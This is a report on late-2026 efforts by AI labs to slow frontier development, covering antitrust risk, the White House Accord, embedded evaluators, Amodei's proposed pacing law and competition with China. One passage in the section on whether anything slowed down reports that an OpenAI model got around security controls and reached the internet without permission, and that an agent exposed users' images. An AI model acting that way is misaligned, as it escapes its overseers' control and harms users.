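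Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without breaking the law. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Critics of corporate power disliked the idea, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman took a middle position, saying that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

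On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competitors can reach an illegal agreement through public statements, but a court needs more than evidence that they hold the same opinion. Altman matched only one specific promise, to admit evaluators, which takes no product away from anyone. The subscribers will probably struggle to prove an agreement or a loss. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with each other.

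In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department already offers a form of guidance, in which a company describes a plan and the department states whether it currently intends to sue. That answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

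Companies can no longer ask the European Commission to exempt a particular agreement, as they could until 2004, and must now judge for themselves whether its benefits justify it. Constantin points out that the only soft safe harbor the Commission has since written for standards between competitors covers sustainability. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be about $6.8 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

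A law would avoid most of these problems. Competitors are allowed to lobby for one together, and a lab can obey a legal limit without agreeing to anything with its rivals.

### The White House Accord and the evaluators

The first arrangement to cover several labs was voluntary. On September 29, less than three weeks after the essay, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

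These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, which the September replies did not. But a company could meet both deadlines and still improve its models as fast as before. The companies also could not safely add a private agreement to limit their pace and rely on the president's approval as a legal defense. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

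Embedded evaluators were at work before either deadline. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each examine part of its work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

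After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR soon estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

METR now works inside both of the labs with the largest AI revenue, so it is in a good position to check whether they are keeping to the same pace. But if an outside body carries one company's plans to another, a court may treat that as collusion between the companies. METR could avoid this by reporting only whether each lab had kept within a published limit, though no such limit currently exists.

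### What Amodei proposed in November

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which turns from talks between labs to a law that would bind them. It sets out five principles for regulating companies at or near the frontier. The table compares the principles with steps Anthropic has taken.

| Principle | What the law would require | Related step at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a lab starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Limited internal use of one model while it improved monitoring |
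| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's at every frontier lab | METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| A speed limit on AI that builds AI | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
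| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | At least six weeks' delay to the next model's pretraining |

This goes much further than the plan Amodei proposed in June, which would have let a lab keep using a blocked model for its own research. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. That would leave existing liability unchanged.

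Amodei considered two ways to pace the whole industry. A government could limit the computing power that labs spend on AI research, or block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. He prefers the second because it rewards labs for making safer models, and he suggested that a federal center could decide when a pause was needed.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favors limits on research compute instead. He argues that nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to avoid disputed decisions about which models to block. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge a safety argument, which is an advantage when the labs have this much money to spend on arguing. But someone would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

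Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raising the limit as confidence in safety grew. They also wanted common standards, so that a careful company would not be at a disadvantage. The plan was less detailed than Amodei's and did not mention a role for government, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

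OpenAI suggested perplexity as a possible measure for such limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki admitted that the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses much of what a model gains by reasoning through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's published figures also came from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity is not yet a measure that every lab trusts, which a limit would need. Altman had already taken OpenAI's staff through three industry proposals in October, according to The Information's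 *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which describes how hard it is for the labs to agree.

### Whether anything slowed down

Some individual projects did slow down. OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It also paused training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). In one incident, an agent used public chatbot services and exposed users' images. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their delays hurt their competitive position.

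Anthropic's six-week delay moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These reassignments may matter more than the delay, since the staff won't automatically return to their old teams when pretraining starts.

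Customers would have noticed little change in the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about five months after it first offered Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, which ended 18 days after Amodei's first essay. Fourth-quarter figures are not out, but Anthropic's compute commitments grew from roughly $800 billion in the October filing to $900.9 billion on November 10. Some of that compute will serve customers or safety research, and most of it will arrive years from now. Still, a company that expected a long slowdown would have had a reason to wait before signing new commitments.

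In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the date it had set the previous autumn. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

METR's estimate mostly covers the time before the labs began to talk about pacing, so it can't show whether Anthropic has slowed since. It does help put the six-week delay in proportion. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of the year and had progressed at twice the previous year's speed for the other 46, it would still have advanced about 77% faster than in the previous year (2 × 46/52).

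Research continues during the delay. Lifland's model predicts that postponing the pretraining run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would expose a fake pause. METR could help settle this question by reporting how Anthropic used its chips in those weeks.

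The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it for years. Lifland estimates that it would then delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By the same estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

The delay is shorter than all the waits added together because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.5 times. If W is the length of the wait, and v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds, the lab loses

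W × (1 − v₁/v₂).

By that calculation, a 14-day wait causes a delay of 2.8 days, or about 17 days over six new models, which is close to Lifland's first estimate. Häggström multiplied 14 days by six models and got 84 days, because he generously assumed that research would stop during each wait, and he still considered that far too little.

Less than three months have passed since the first essay, and a real change of pace might take longer to appear. So far the labs have held back particular models and one training run, but there is no sign that AI as a whole is advancing more slowly.

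### China, outsiders, secrecy and money

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, a lead of L months gives the American labs L extra months to do their work before the Chinese labs catch up, however much they slow down. If they slow to a fraction f of their present speed, the Chinese labs catch up after L/(1 − f) months. At full speed, the American labs would have made the same progress in f × L/(1 − f) months, which is always L months less. With a nine-month lead, half speed gives them 18 months to do nine months' work, and three-quarters speed gives them 36 months to do 27 months' work.

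Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Unless the American lead over China grows or China slows down too, American labs could gain a year at most, and that would use up their lead. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to lengthen the lead, and he welcomed a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Chinese labs might also slow down unintentionally if American labs did, since some of them learn from American models and would have weaker ones to copy.

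Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than any lead will last. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China refuses. If he is right about the time needed, no agreement among American companies will be enough, though one would be useful now if a year is sufficient, as Amodei hopes.

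China would be an obstacle to a slowdown even if no lab had any customers. AI revenue doesn't make that obstacle worse, and probably eases it, because the American labs earn far more from AI than their Chinese rivals, and those sales help pay for the computing power that keeps them ahead.

Revenue makes it harder to deal with companies outside the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter. A newcomer that won 5% of that while they held back would earn $1.35 billion a quarter. This would not pay for developing frontier models, but it would help persuade investors to fund an attempt. The six companies with December deadlines do not include Mistral or any Chinese developer. A law could cover every company that sells in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading a foreign open-weight model.

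Revenue makes it easier in some ways, and harder in others, for a lab to hide its progress. Sales of older models pay for research that nobody outside can observe, so a lab can keep going without releasing anything new. But revenue also pays for evaluators, and now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it must publish its spending every quarter. Secrecy would be a problem at poor labs too, and giving evaluators good access should reduce it at rich ones.

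The antitrust risk grows with revenue. When customers spend more, they can claim larger damages from an agreement that left them with worse models. Courts also worry more about deals between dominant companies than between small ones. Two struggling start-ups could probably have agreed to delay a model in 2021 without being sued.

Revenue matters most when a slowdown has to last. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which added about $260 billion to the company's value. There were other reasons to buy that day, including rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking. Investors also had little to fear, because the delay left every current model on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). But if the slower pace lasted a year or two, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power it ordered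 in the expectation of much faster growth, even if every lab slowed down together and Anthropic kept its customers.
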